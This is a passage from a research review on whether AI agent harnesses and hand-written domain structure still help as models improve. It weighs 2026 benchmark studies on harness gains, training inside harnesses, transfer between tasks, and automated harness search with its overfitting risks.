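Haiku therefore did no worse with less structure, and the test did not reproduce the reversal. The test had little chance to, because Haiku couldn't score higher with help on ordinary tasks it already passed every time, and the only hard task was hard because of the prescriptive harness. Alfred and Bob also think their tasks were probably too easy for Haiku to need the extra structure.

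Results from a larger set of models partly support the reversal. Ramp, the company with the file converter, ran coding tasks on models in their developers' harnesses and in a generic harness with only a shell. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares the results for 13 models with their scores on a general intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table shows the three models that lost most in the generic harness and the three that lost least. The last column is the change in the share of tasks failed.

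| Model | Index | Generic harness | Own harness | Gain | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 42.6% | 52.4% | 9.8 | down 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 55.4% | 64.4% | 9.0 | down 20% |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 0.8 | down 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 60.6% | 70.4% | 9.8 | down 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 71.2% | 67.8% | −3.4 | up 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.0% | 73.4% | 0.4 | down 1% |

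Across all 13 models, the stronger ones tended to gain less from their own harness. The index accounted for about 30% of the variation, and a trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in 20. Other factors also affect the gain. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra are almost equal on the index, but one gained less than a point and the other almost ten. The two strongest models in the table are both from Anthropic, so the low gains at the top could reflect something about Claude Code or how Anthropic trains its models.

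*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents AARRI-Bench, a benchmark of 82 tasks that are simple for a human researcher but that agents often get wrong, such as judging whether a paper makes a real advance. In the minimal harness mini-swe-agent, replacing MiniMax-M2.7 with Claude Opus 4.7 raised the success rate by 11.5 points, from 56.8% to 68.3%. In Claude Code, a fuller harness, the same replacement raised it by 6.1 points, from 56.1% to 62.2%. The fuller harness seems to have roughly halved the benefit of the better model, which looks like direct support for Sutton's argument that structure limits such gains.

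However, the size of the effect depends on which weaker model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6 scored 56.4% in the minimal harness, almost the same as MiniMax, but only 51.3% in Claude Code. Moving from Kimi to Opus adds 11.9 points in the minimal harness and 10.9 in Claude Code, so the two gains are almost equal. The benchmark also has few tasks, and the gap between Opus's higher score in the minimal harness and its score in Claude Code amounts to five of them.

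A gap of five tasks could be due to chance. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University study that ran five models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. On the 45 hardest coding problems, switching harnesses changed 13% of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same setup. If AARRI-Bench is equally noisy, a rerun would change about 11 of its 82 outcomes and typically move the total score by three or four tasks. On the study's larger set of nearly 500 tasks, the most full-featured harness and the most minimal one scored within five points of each other, although cost varied as much as threefold.

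Cuadron and Gupta's results don't fit well with Freehand's reversal. The fuller harnesses did the most harm to the weakest model they tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, raising the rate at which it broke existing code from 26% to between 36% and 62%. But none of those harnesses came from GLM's developer, whereas Freehand was compared with harnesses made by the models' own developers. A weak model may need a full harness mainly when it has learned in training to rely on that harness, as seems to have happened with the smallest Nemotron and its file tools.

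An average near zero can also hide large effects. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the model developers' own harnesses with LangChain's deepagents on 80 private programming tasks. The developer's harness was 1.25 points behind with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points ahead with GPT-5.5, neither of which is a clear difference. But with Opus, it was 9 points behind on the 61 tasks from software projects and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. If it is real, the same harness can help or hinder a strong model, depending on the task.

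### Help that weak models can't use

In tests of legal reasoning, added structure helped strong models and harmed weak ones. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions that require applying written rules to a case, such as how much US federal tax someone owes. With direct prompting, the model received the whole statute, the facts and the question, and answered in one pass. With a harness, the model used shell commands to search a file containing the statute, and could run code for the arithmetic. One harness, Terminus-KIRA, is also meant to keep the model from finishing too early.

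On the tax calculations, the Terminus-KIRA harness raised GPT-5.2's score from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%. It lowered the scores of two open models, Qwen3.5-35B from 34% to 11% and Qwen3.5-122B from 37% to 20%. On questions about airline baggage fees, every open model's score fell to almost zero. The two Qwen models had done slightly better than GPT-5.2 with direct prompting, so ignorance of tax alone can't explain their low scores in the harness. They were much worse at finding and applying the rules over a long series of steps.

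The test probably exaggerates the contrast. Each question had a ten-minute limit, and a run counted as wrong if it exceeded the limit, crashed or gave an unreadable answer. Qwen3.5-122B used an average of 401,000 tokens per question in a related harness, so it may not have finished some of the questions it got wrong. The researchers also turned off reasoning for the two GPT models, which meant those models could work in steps with the harness but not with direct prompting. With reasoning turned on, they might have gained less from the harness.

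These results don't contradict Freehand's, because the comparisons use different baselines. Direct prompting gives the model no tools, while Freehand gives it a shell. A strong model can gain a lot from a shell and then lose a little when given instructions on how to use it.

If weak models can't use the help and strong ones don't need it, models in between should gain most. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) found this pattern with harnesses that a model revises based on experience. The study independently varied the model that revises the harness and the model that then works in it, so that a good reviser couldn't make a poor user look better.

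How the structure is added also matters. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested two ways of adding domain-specific structure on chemistry tasks. One put the structure in the harness code. The other gave written guidance to a second copy of the model, which reviewed the first copy's steps and could replace them. The baseline was mini-swe-agent. The table gives the results for the two weakest of the four models.

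| Model | Baseline | Structure in code | Guided reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (weaker) | 16.0% | 48.0% | 36.0% |

The structure in code was about equally effective for both models. It removed 38% of failures for Qwen, the weaker model, and 37% for DeepSeek, though Qwen gained more points (32 against 25). The guided reviewer helped DeepSeek more, removing 36% of its failures but only 24% of Qwen's, because reviewing another agent's work takes skill. Without the guidance, reviewing lowered Qwen's score from 16% to 12%.

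Domain-specific structure also kept its value in Rodionov's puzzle-game agents. At extra high effort, the specialised agent led the general one by 20.6 points with GPT-5.5 and by 21.4 with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. That lead rose from 42% to 73% of the points the general agent missed. The specialised agent used more inference with both models, but the difference was much smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol.

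### "The next model makes it useless"

Some developers claim much more than these results support. In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, Stanislav Zmiev (2026) writes, "For every AI workflow we define, the next model makes it useless." *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that almost all work on harnesses will "dissolve into the next generation of models", and that teams that treat a harness as a permanent product will spend a year removing it.

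Zmiev supports the claim with a history of techniques and the models that made them unnecessary. In this account, OpenAI's o1 ended the need for prompts that tell a model to reason step by step. GPT-5.4 could keep track of a long list of tasks without a special planning mode. Claude Opus 5.5 then made decisions well enough that cheaper models no longer had to consult a stronger one. Zmiev also observes that people often keep using a technique, or even start using it, after the best models no longer need it.

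Researchers at the Wharton School, including Ethan Mollick, tested step-by-step prompts in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025) by asking models difficult science questions 25 times each. Telling the model to think step by step raised the average score of some older models by more than 10 points. It raised the scores of the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini by only about 3 points, and their answers took 20% to 80% longer. The instruction also caused some models to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. These results support Zmiev on step-by-step prompts, but the example favours Zmiev's view because developers already train reasoning models to think step by step.

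The other evidence is less relevant to the claim. According to Zmiev, the programmer Dan Luu asked agents to implement the compression format Zstd with 26 instructions about testing and a few popular skills. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and those with the popular skills did worse. This is a good reason to distrust popular advice about testing, but it doesn't rule out that some of the instructions helped. Showing that a new model makes an instruction useless also requires showing that the instruction helped the previous model.

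Zmiev also cites a coding benchmark, DeepSWE, on which mini-swe-agent matched or beat Claude Code and Codex. This result agrees with Freehand but doesn't quite fit Zmiev's own advice to give Opus 5.5 a short prompt in Claude Code, which already includes more than 20 tools and thousands of words of instructions. In practice, the essay argues against the extra layer that developers build on top, with fixed roles and stages for several agents.

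Zmiev makes exceptions that the slogan leaves out: many skills and guardrails remain relevant, a procedure for getting requirements from the user still helps, and people who run small models on their own computers still need many of the old workflows. Anthropic's application builder, which lost its sprints but kept its planner and evaluator, fits this milder version of the slogan.

### What shape the curve could have

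On a given set of tasks, structure repairs some of the model's failures and spoils some of its successes. Suppose the model passes a share *p* of the tasks without the structure, which repairs a share *r* of the failures and spoils a share *s* of the successes. Then the structure gain is:

*G* = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *s*

As the model improves, fewer failures remain to repair and more successes are at risk. *G* can therefore fall from a large gain to a loss even if *r* and *s* never change. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and includes two other kinds of structure that behave differently. Each column gives the model's pass rate on tasks for which it has all the facts it needs.

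| Structure | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure that repairs 40% of failures and spoils 10% of successes | +30 | +15 | 0 | −7.5 |
| Tool that takes skill to use, and repairs a share of failures equal to the pass rate | +16 | +25 | +16 | +5 |
| Fact that one task in ten requires and the model can't find out | +2 | +5 | +8 | +9.5 |

The fixed procedure produces the curve that Freehand describes, and micjm's data and the worked examples in Medprompt roughly fit that curve. The procedure also limits progress in the way Sutton's argument requires. When the model's own pass rate rises from 20% to 80%, the pass rate with the procedure rises only from 50% to 80%, so the system gains half as much, even though the procedure spoils no larger a share of the strong model's successes than of the weak one's. To learn whether a preset really restricts a stronger model more,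 researchers would have to report how many tasks it repaired and how many it spoiled for each model, as well as the two totals.

The gain from a tool rises and then falls as models get stronger. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* reports this pattern, and the tests on tax law may show the rising part of it. The gain from supplying a missing fact rises with model strength, because a better model can do more with the fact. The map projection that Zhang and Long found in one of the SkillsBench skills is one such fact.

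Individual results can fall far from any of these curves. Claude Opus 5 is a strong model, yet it gained a lot from a fuller harness in one test by Li and colleagues. Differences between model families can be larger than the effect of a generation of progress, so comparing models from several companies gives only a rough idea of the slope. A better test would use the same harness with four or five generations of one family, on tasks that even the newest model often fails.

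None of these tests did that. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that the gain from every kind of structure shrinks steadily as models get stronger. The gain from general instructions about how to work probably does shrink, but there is much less evidence of this for domain-specific procedures. Rodionov's specialised agent recovered a larger share of the missed points with the stronger model, and the code for the chemistry tasks removed about the same share of failures for each of the two weakest models.

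## Has domain knowledge moved from the application into training?

OpenAI's o3 did by itself some of the checking that designers had to write into the earlier contest system's procedure. This may not mean that general progress has replaced human knowledge, because AI companies also train their models on particular kinds of work, using material that people prepare for the purpose. If a new model no longer needs a written procedure for invoices because its developer trained it on thousands of invoices, people are still supplying the knowledge, but during training, where application developers don't see it.

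How much this matters depends on whether training a model for one job also improves it at others. If training on invoices also makes it better at insurance claims and software, more training can replace many separate procedures, much as Sutton would expect. If it helps only with invoices, someone has to prepare new material for every job, and the human effort has only moved from the application into training.

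### Three ways to train a model for one kind of work

The first way to put domain knowledge into training is to choose the training text. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this in the letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. The first LLMs learned from the public web, which covers a huge range of subjects. Progress became harder once developers had used nearly all of it. To improve a model in a niche of finance or healthcare, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of text about that niche, remove the poor and duplicated parts, and paraphrase the rest. The model then learns to predict this text like any other.

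Developers can also provide worked examples. An expert does the task and records each step, and training makes the model more likely to take the same steps in a similar situation. For an invoice, the record might show the expert opening the purchase order, comparing the goods receipt and then posting the payment. Such examples are close to a written procedure, except that the model has to infer the rule from them. The expert can also be another model. *Orchard*, a Microsoft project for training agents, collected 107,000 records of work by two larger models for its coding agent.

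A model sometimes needs worked examples before it can learn by trial and error. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B by trial and error on SciWorld, a text simulation of a science laboratory, but it almost never succeeded, even after extensive training. They then trained it on expert demonstrations and records of its own attempts in two other environments. Its success rate reached 18%, and further trial and error raised that to about 38%.

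This trial and error is reinforcement learning, the third way. The model practises in a simulated environment, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Ng calls these environments "RL gyms" and says that developers build many of them, each for a narrow set of tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, describe one from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. It simulates the customer service department of an online shop for computer parts, with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. Training repeats these steps:

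1. The model attempts the same task 16 times, each time in its own copy of the shop.
2. A second language model marks every attempt against criteria written by experts. One criterion is that the reply should point out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card.
3. Each attempt scores the share of the criteria that it meets.
4. Training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely and the behaviour in the worse ones less likely.

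After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the model GLM 4.6 passed 36.76% of 150 tasks that Surge AI had kept aside, up from 25.37%.

The experts' criteria describe a correct reply but not how to arrive at it, much like Ramp's test for a converted file. The model has to find the method by trial and error, which is learning in Sutton's sense. So a practice environment contains less of the knowledge that Sutton warned about than a written procedure does. But people still had to invent the shop and its policies and write 1,000 tasks about it.

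### Training a model inside its harness

The harness can be part of the practice environment too. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, a guest essay on the site Latent Space, McAteer (2026) argues that this is why developers can keep deleting parts of their harnesses. A company trains the model inside a harness, and the model learns to do what part of the harness did. Developers remove that part, and the cycle starts again with something the model can't yet do.

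McAteer gives three examples from coding agents. OpenAI trained codex-1, released in May 2025, with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. It later described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows by "compaction", or condensing the record of its work when a window fills up. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company had deleted 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code.

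These examples fit the theory but don't establish it. Claude Code may need fewer instructions because Anthropic trained its models inside it, because the models became better at understanding brief requests, or because some of the old instructions never helped. Compaction is also general structure, so learning it needn't teach a model anything about invoices. McAteer excludes permissions and trust from the cycle, which seems right, because if the model decides which payments need approval, the company no longer has an independent limit on payments.

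There is better evidence that training a model inside a harness improves its results in that harness. Open training tools usually couldn't run a complicated product such as Codex, so researchers trained models in a simplified loop and then used them in the real harness. Microsoft instead placed a proxy, a small program, between the harness and the model. The harness runs normally while the proxy records every call to the model, and these records become training data. Microsoft used this method to train a personal assistant on 200 synthetic tasks spread across several harnesses. The assistant's success rate in Codex rose from 18.6% to 51.5%.

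But a model may learn the peculiarities of the harness instead of the work. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes three ways this happens:

- The model gets used to one format for requesting tools and makes errors in another.
- It relies on the order in which the harness presents earlier steps, and does worse when the order changes.
- It depends on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop, and can't plan well without those prompts.

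*OpenForgeRL* (2026) tested how much of what a model learns in one harness carries over to others. Researchers trained one copy of a model in a harness called ZeroClaw and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together, on the same tasks. The first copy improved by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, where it had not trained. The second improved by 9.5 and 20.3. The second copy had an advantage in those two harnesses because it had trained in them, but it also did better than the first in ZeroClaw, which both copies had trained in.

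Several developers therefore vary the harness during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses many small harnesses based on the same minimal loop, because commercial ones contain so many instructions and safeguards that they steer the model. Varying the harness reduces the model's dependence on any one of them but doesn't remove it. Microsoft's *Orchard* (2026) reports that its coding model still scored from 45.0% to 64.3% depending on the harness. A small model trained with the method in *Harness-S* (2026) also improved in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower in both than in the harness it had trained in.

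Gai and colleagues found that some harnesses are also too demanding for a model of the same size to learn. They found this on competition mathematics, and again with tiny models that wrote correctly nested brackets or solved the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where training on more records of the harness's searches made little difference. On the brackets, though, a model of the same size could learn a simpler harness that deleted a few symbols after a mistake and tried again.

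### Is human training data a loophole in the lesson?

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 blog post from the machine learning conference ICLR, argues that LLMs may be evidence against Sutton's argument. Sutton warns researchers against building their own knowledge into a system, but his essay sets no limit on the human knowledge in the training data. A chess program can generate unlimited training games by playing itself, whereas text has to come from people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Generating text with another model doesn't avoid the problem, because that model learned from people too. The post concludes that larger LLMs have made AI more dependent on handcrafted knowledge.

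The post's best example is "data ablations", in which developers choose training data by how much it improves scores on selected benchmarks. Programmers once wrote hundreds of patterns into a language system by hand. According to the post, developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. These examples cover the common cases, but language also has many rare ones, and nobody knows which are missing from the data. Developers then deal with failures one at a time, as they do when they add parts to a harness.

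The post also says that OpenAI had exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, when it reported its results. The post takes this as a sign that even OpenAI considers task-specific knowledge the best strategy. This is weak evidence, because access doesn't show how OpenAI used the data. The post itself notes that Gemini 3 reportedly did better without access.

The loophole is real, but Sutton's historical examples already contain it. The speech recognisers that he counts as a success for computation learned from recordings of people. Unlike their rivals, they could improve with more data and computation without anyone writing new rules. A hundred examples are therefore better than a hand-written pattern if the model learns something from them that it can use elsewhere. If it learns only that pattern, the post's comparison with the old systems is fair.

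Ng describes the work similarly but is more optimistic. He says that people learn a far wider range of tasks than models do, from much less text and practice, and that improving a model requires many manual decisions about data. But he expects this piecemeal work, together with models' limited generalisation, to keep progress rapid. His example of LLMs struggling to use simple websites reliably is now dated, as GPT-6 Astra has since completed about three quarters of the desktop computer tasks in the Freehand study. AI companies may have achieved that score by building the practice environments Ng described, so it doesn't contradict his account.

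Sutton thinks LLMs fit the lesson in two ways. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he called them "a classic case" in some respects, because adding human knowledge makes them better and so "it feels good". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a conversation with Sutton and his former student, he says LLMs first showed how far learning from the internet could scale, but the finite supply of human text will eventually hold them back.

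He doesn't think synthetic data will solve this, and calls it "a big mistake", because any simulation people write is tiny compared with the world. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, a company would need echolocation experts before it could generate useful data. Javed would rather have the drone learn from its own flights. Applied to office work, this objection means that a model can learn from Surge AI's simulated shop only what the shop's designers thought to include.

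Patel gives the strongest reply in a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he argues that human data can be a starting point for learning from experience. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, began with human games and still became better than any human, although AlphaZero later did better without them. Patel also borrows the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Similarly, a model with no human data would never have solved enough olympiad problems for reinforcement learning to improve it.

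The SciWorld experiment supports Patel on this point, because trial and error failed until the model had seen demonstrations. But Patel accepts much of Sutton's criticism. He calls today's practice environments "human furnished playgrounds" for skills that people have chosen in advance. He also thinks the systems that eventually succeed LLMs will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. Even if human data is a good way to start, developers may need a new practice environment for each skill.

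### Does practice at one job help with another?

Sutton told Patel, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He said that when a model generalises well, researchers have usually adjusted it until it did. To test transfer, Liu and colleagues trained each copy of their small model in one of four text environments, then tested it in all four. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Trained in | ALFWorld (housework) | WebShop (shopping) | Sokoban (puzzle) | SciWorld (laboratory) |
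|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them yet | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Each copy improved a lot in its own environment and got worse in the other three. This happened even when the environments were similar. ALFWorld, a simulated household, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, both involve finding and handling objects, but training on ALFWorld nearly halved the SciWorld score. Realism wasn't important either, since training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle did less damage overall than training on ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues reduced many of the losses by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the model's input, so that it had to learn to pick out what mattered.

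A larger experiment gave the opposite result. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model about 15 times the size of Liu's, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming on real projects, rose by 5.8 percentage points.

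Changes in how the model worked may explain this result. After the office training, it ran formal tests on nearly twice the share of programming tasks, reread less material, and wrote shorter fixes that were closer to the official ones. Ritchie and colleagues think that long office tasks taught the model to keep track of its goals and check its results. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't compare these tasks with shorter or simpler ones. They work for Surge AI, which benefits if customers believe its kind of data is widely useful.

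Results from other environments fall between these two. The model that practised in Surge AI's computer shop improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks, compared with 11.4 points on new tasks in the shop. The largest outside gain was on another simulation of retail customer service. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores on unfamiliar kinds of tools by only about one point on average. Adapting the practice environment as the model learned produced two to four times that gain.

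Whether training on one task helps with another can depend heavily on the pair of tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models on social tasks. Training on haggling in one simulated marketplace raised the score in another from 0.174 to 0.491, but training on scheduling meetings made models worse at haggling and at job interviews. Transfer may also depend on the model's pretraining data. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, concludes that reinforcement learning often brings out knowledge the model already has. Subjects that were rare in the pretraining data, such as abstract logic, benefit little from training on other subjects.

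The best explanation of these results is that general working habits can carry over between jobs, while knowledge of one job mostly helps with that job and similar ones. One such habit is running tests before finishing, which LangChain had to add to its harness by hand. Qwen seems to have learned to do this in programming too by training on office tasks, so one round of training may replace similar instructions in many applications. But nothing in these studies suggests that a model trained on scheduling will know how to match an invoice with a goods receipt.

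This explanation needs more testing. The positive results come mainly from larger models and more varied tasks, and no study here varied model size and task variety separately. Researchers should also report how much transfer there is relative to direct training. For jobs A and B, they could calculate:

*T* = improvement at B from practising A ÷ improvement at B from practising B

If *T* is close to 1, a company can train a model for one job and need little extra training for the other. If *T* is close to 0, someone has to build a second environment. In Liu's table, *T* is negative for all twelve pairs, ranging from about −3% to −40%. We can't calculate *T* for the office experiment because Ritchie and colleagues didn't train another copy of the model on software tasks.

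Even with no transfer, moving knowledge into training would spread the cost of encoding it across many customers. An AI company can build one environment for reconciling invoices and sell the resulting model to thousands of customers, who would otherwise each write a procedure. Each customer would still have to supply its own price tolerance.

### Help that disappears before the test

A developer might also write procedures that help a model only during training. In *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a strong teacher model, GPT-5.5, does this writing instead. It advises a small student model during reinforcement learning, and the student then takes the test without the advice.

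Advice can help because this kind of training learns from differences between attempts at the same task. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts include both successes and failures is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *p*ⁿ

The student learns from a set of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. With eight attempts and a 1% success rate, this happens in only about 8% of cases. Advice that raises the success rate to 20% increases that share to 83%, but advice that makes every attempt succeed would leave the student with nothing to learn from.

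After every ten training steps, the teacher examines the student's attempts and works out why it is failing. In ALFWorld, for example, the student often put away only one of two objects, so the teacher wrote a strategy for finding the second. The system tries new advice on tasks reserved for testing, and the teacher decides whether to keep, change or drop it. At most about half of the practice includes this advice, so the student also learns to work without it. In one run, as the student improved, the teacher replaced step-by-step procedures with short reminders about particular mistakes.

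In ALFWorld, a student with 1.5 billion parameters completed 93.9% of tasks without help, compared with 86.7% for a model trained the same way but without a teacher. On questions that required searching for information, a larger student scored 46.1%, compared with a baseline of 42.1%. The larger student had trained on only two question sets, but its advantage was about as large on five others (4.1 points) as on those two (3.8 points). Transfer between question sets is easier than transfer between jobs, however. The baseline scores also come from earlier papers, so differences between research groups may account for some of the gains.

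The details of the help mattered a lot. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of written skills from an earlier project, the ALFWorld student scored 78.6%, worse than with no help. It scored 86.0% when it received advice on every task, and 79.8% when new advice wasn't tested. So a procedure that doesn't suit the learner can hold it back during training, just as an outdated one can in a harness.

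AutoScaffold shows that a model can benefit from domain-specific procedures and then work without them. It also removes the need for people to write those procedures, and the teacher costs a few dollars per run. But people still supplied the tasks and the scoring, and GPT-5.5 already had a great deal of knowledge about housework and searching. All the students had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the experiments don't show what would happen with a leading model, which has no stronger model to teach it.

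## Can models find the structure that people now build?

Developers can remove a written procedure from an application because a stronger model no longer needs it, or because an AI company has trained the model to do without it. A third possibility is that domain-specific structure stays useful but models write it instead of people. A model could try changes to the harness on test tasks and keep the ones that work. AutoScaffold's teacher model did something similar with its advice, but these changes would stay in the application.

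This would fit Sutton's advice to build in methods of discovery rather than the discoveries themselves. A program that searches for better harnesses needn't contain anything about invoices. It might find that an agent makes fewer mistakes when it compares the goods receipt first. The company could repeat the search with each new model to see whether the rule still helps. The structure gain *G* could then stay high for many generations of models without contradicting Sutton, because *G* measures whether structure helps, regardless of whether a person or a program wrote it.

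In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Lilian Weng describes how these searches have expanded. Early systems rewrote only the prompt, and later ones rearranged whole workflows or edited the harness's code. Some are now designed to improve the program that does the searching. Weng expects harnesses to contain fewer hand-written rules as a result. Models may eventually absorb many of the improvements, but they will still need an interface to outside tools and information.

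### One round of the search

The model that does the work stays the same throughout. A second model, the optimizer, edits the harness around it. A careful search goes like this:

1. Start with a small harness, such as a shell and a command for submitting the answer.
2. Run it on some practice tasks and save the traces and scores.
3. Let the optimizer read the failed runs and look for the causes.
4. Let it propose a change to the prompts, tools or code.
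5. Score the changed harness on tasks that the optimizer hasn't seen.
6. Keep the change if the score rises, and otherwise go back to the previous version.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then score the final harness once on a third set of tasks.

Developers follow much the same loop by hand. The third set of tasks is necessary because step 6 favours harnesses that were lucky in step 5.

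*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that shows how one round can work. An agent must fix a reported bug in a program such as Django, a widely used tool for building websites. It edits the code correctly and then commits the edit, which records it in the project's history. But the benchmark collects only uncommitted changes, so it receives an empty file and marks the task as failed.

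The trace shows that the agent committed too early, whereas the score alone might lead the optimizer to treat the repair as wrong. The optimizer therefore adds a step in which the agent lists its uncommitted changes before it finishes, and the new harness is then scored on other bugs. Hao and colleagues report that this one change can raise the pass rate by more than 2%.

The new step deals with a peculiarity of the benchmark and contains no knowledge about repairing software. It would be a nuisance in a company that wants its programmers to commit their work. The search can't separate improvements that suit the benchmark from improvements in repairing software, because both raise the score.

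### Learning from twenty tasks

In ReCreate, a cheap model, GPT-5 mini, does the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 is the optimizer. Hao and colleagues tested it on 13 sets of tasks in software repair, data science, mathematics and everyday app use. For each set, the search learned from about 20 tasks, and the researchers kept the rest for the final test. The optimizer works through four tasks at a time and suggests a change for each. It then merges the suggestions and drops those that suit only one task. Without the merging step, the score on Django bugs fell from 60.2% to 57.1%.

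ReCreate's finished agents scored 66.2% on average, compared with 60.1% for the best of three hand-designed methods and 60.6% for the best rival automatic method. The hand-designed methods were general prompting techniques, such as asking the model to criticise its own answer, so the result doesn't show that ReCreate can beat an agent built by an expert in data science. The lead was six points on one set of data science tasks, but only two tasks on Django and one task on the other software project.

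Claude Opus 4.5 already knew a lot about these fields and might simply have written that knowledge down. The researchers checked this with a harness written from a short description of the field, without any practice runs. It did very poorly in most fields except mathematics, so the practice runs must have supplied something the optimizer lacked.

Some of what they supplied was already known. In data science, the working agent often judged a predictive model by its accuracy on the same data it had used to fit the model. The traces pointed to a rule to hold some data back for checking. This rule is standard in statistics textbooks and GPT-5 mini can follow it, but the search showed that this agent needed an explicit instruction to do so.

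The optimizer's ability also mattered. When GPT-5 mini also did the optimizing, the results failed to beat the hand-designed methods in most fields. Weng describes a similar result from STOP, an early system that improved its own improvement program with GPT-4 but made it worse with GPT-3.5. The evidence is mixed, though. According to the newsletter *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack*, *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* found a gap of at most 3.1 points between stronger and weaker optimizers.

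### What goes wrong over many rounds

*HarnessX* (2026), from the Darwin Agent Team, describes a longer search with a more elaborate optimizer that has four stages. The first condenses the traces, which can run to 10 million tokens in one round. The second identifies which tasks are failing and which kinds of change the search hasn't tried. The third writes the changes and predicts which tasks each will help or harm, and the fourth criticises them. Ordinary code then rejects any change that breaks a task the system had already solved.

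In up to 15 rounds, the search improved 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average gain was 14.5 points. The small model Qwen3.5-9B gained the most, rising from 53.0% to 97.0% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. Whether weaker models benefit more, as *HarnessX* concludes, depends on the measure. On software repair, Qwen and GPT-5.4 each gained about 18 points, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 10.9. But the search removed 46% of Claude's original failures, compared with 33% of GPT-5.4's and 24% of Qwen's.

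These gains overstate how well the harnesses would do on new work, because the team scored them on the same tasks that the search had used and mostly reported the best round. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the team puts the chance error of one round's score at about 8.5 points in either direction. If 15 equally good harnesses had independent errors of that size, the best score would be about 7 points above the average. Claude Sonnet's gain of 9.7 points on GAIA could therefore be partly luck, though Qwen's gain of 44 points on ALFWorld is too large for luck to explain.

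The search also kept adding reminders to the harness in response to failures, a mistake that human developers make too. On a set of customer service tasks for a telecoms company, it did this five rounds in a row. The agent's score rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. A sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7%. The score recovered after the optimizer replaced the reminders with a different design. On GAIA, a similar build-up lowered GPT-5.4's score from a peak of 73.8% to 49.5%. Keeping several harnesses, each for a different group of tasks, avoided the decline and raised the score to 87.4%.

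The optimizer's four stages are also structure that people designed, and they mattered little. When the team replaced them with a single Claude Code agent, the score was 86.4%, one task fewer out of 103. The single agent used about 14% more tokens. *VERSE* (2026) also lets the optimizer revise its own harness. This improved all four existing optimizers the researchers tried, on both their test set and newer tasks.

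### Do the changes help with new tasks?

*HarnessCompass* (2026) lists overfitting, in which a harness suits the practice tasks and little else, among the main faults of existing searches. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested for it in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), using a method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which had reported a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. They switched off a component that looks for existing harnesses elsewhere, so that any gain had to come from the method's own search.

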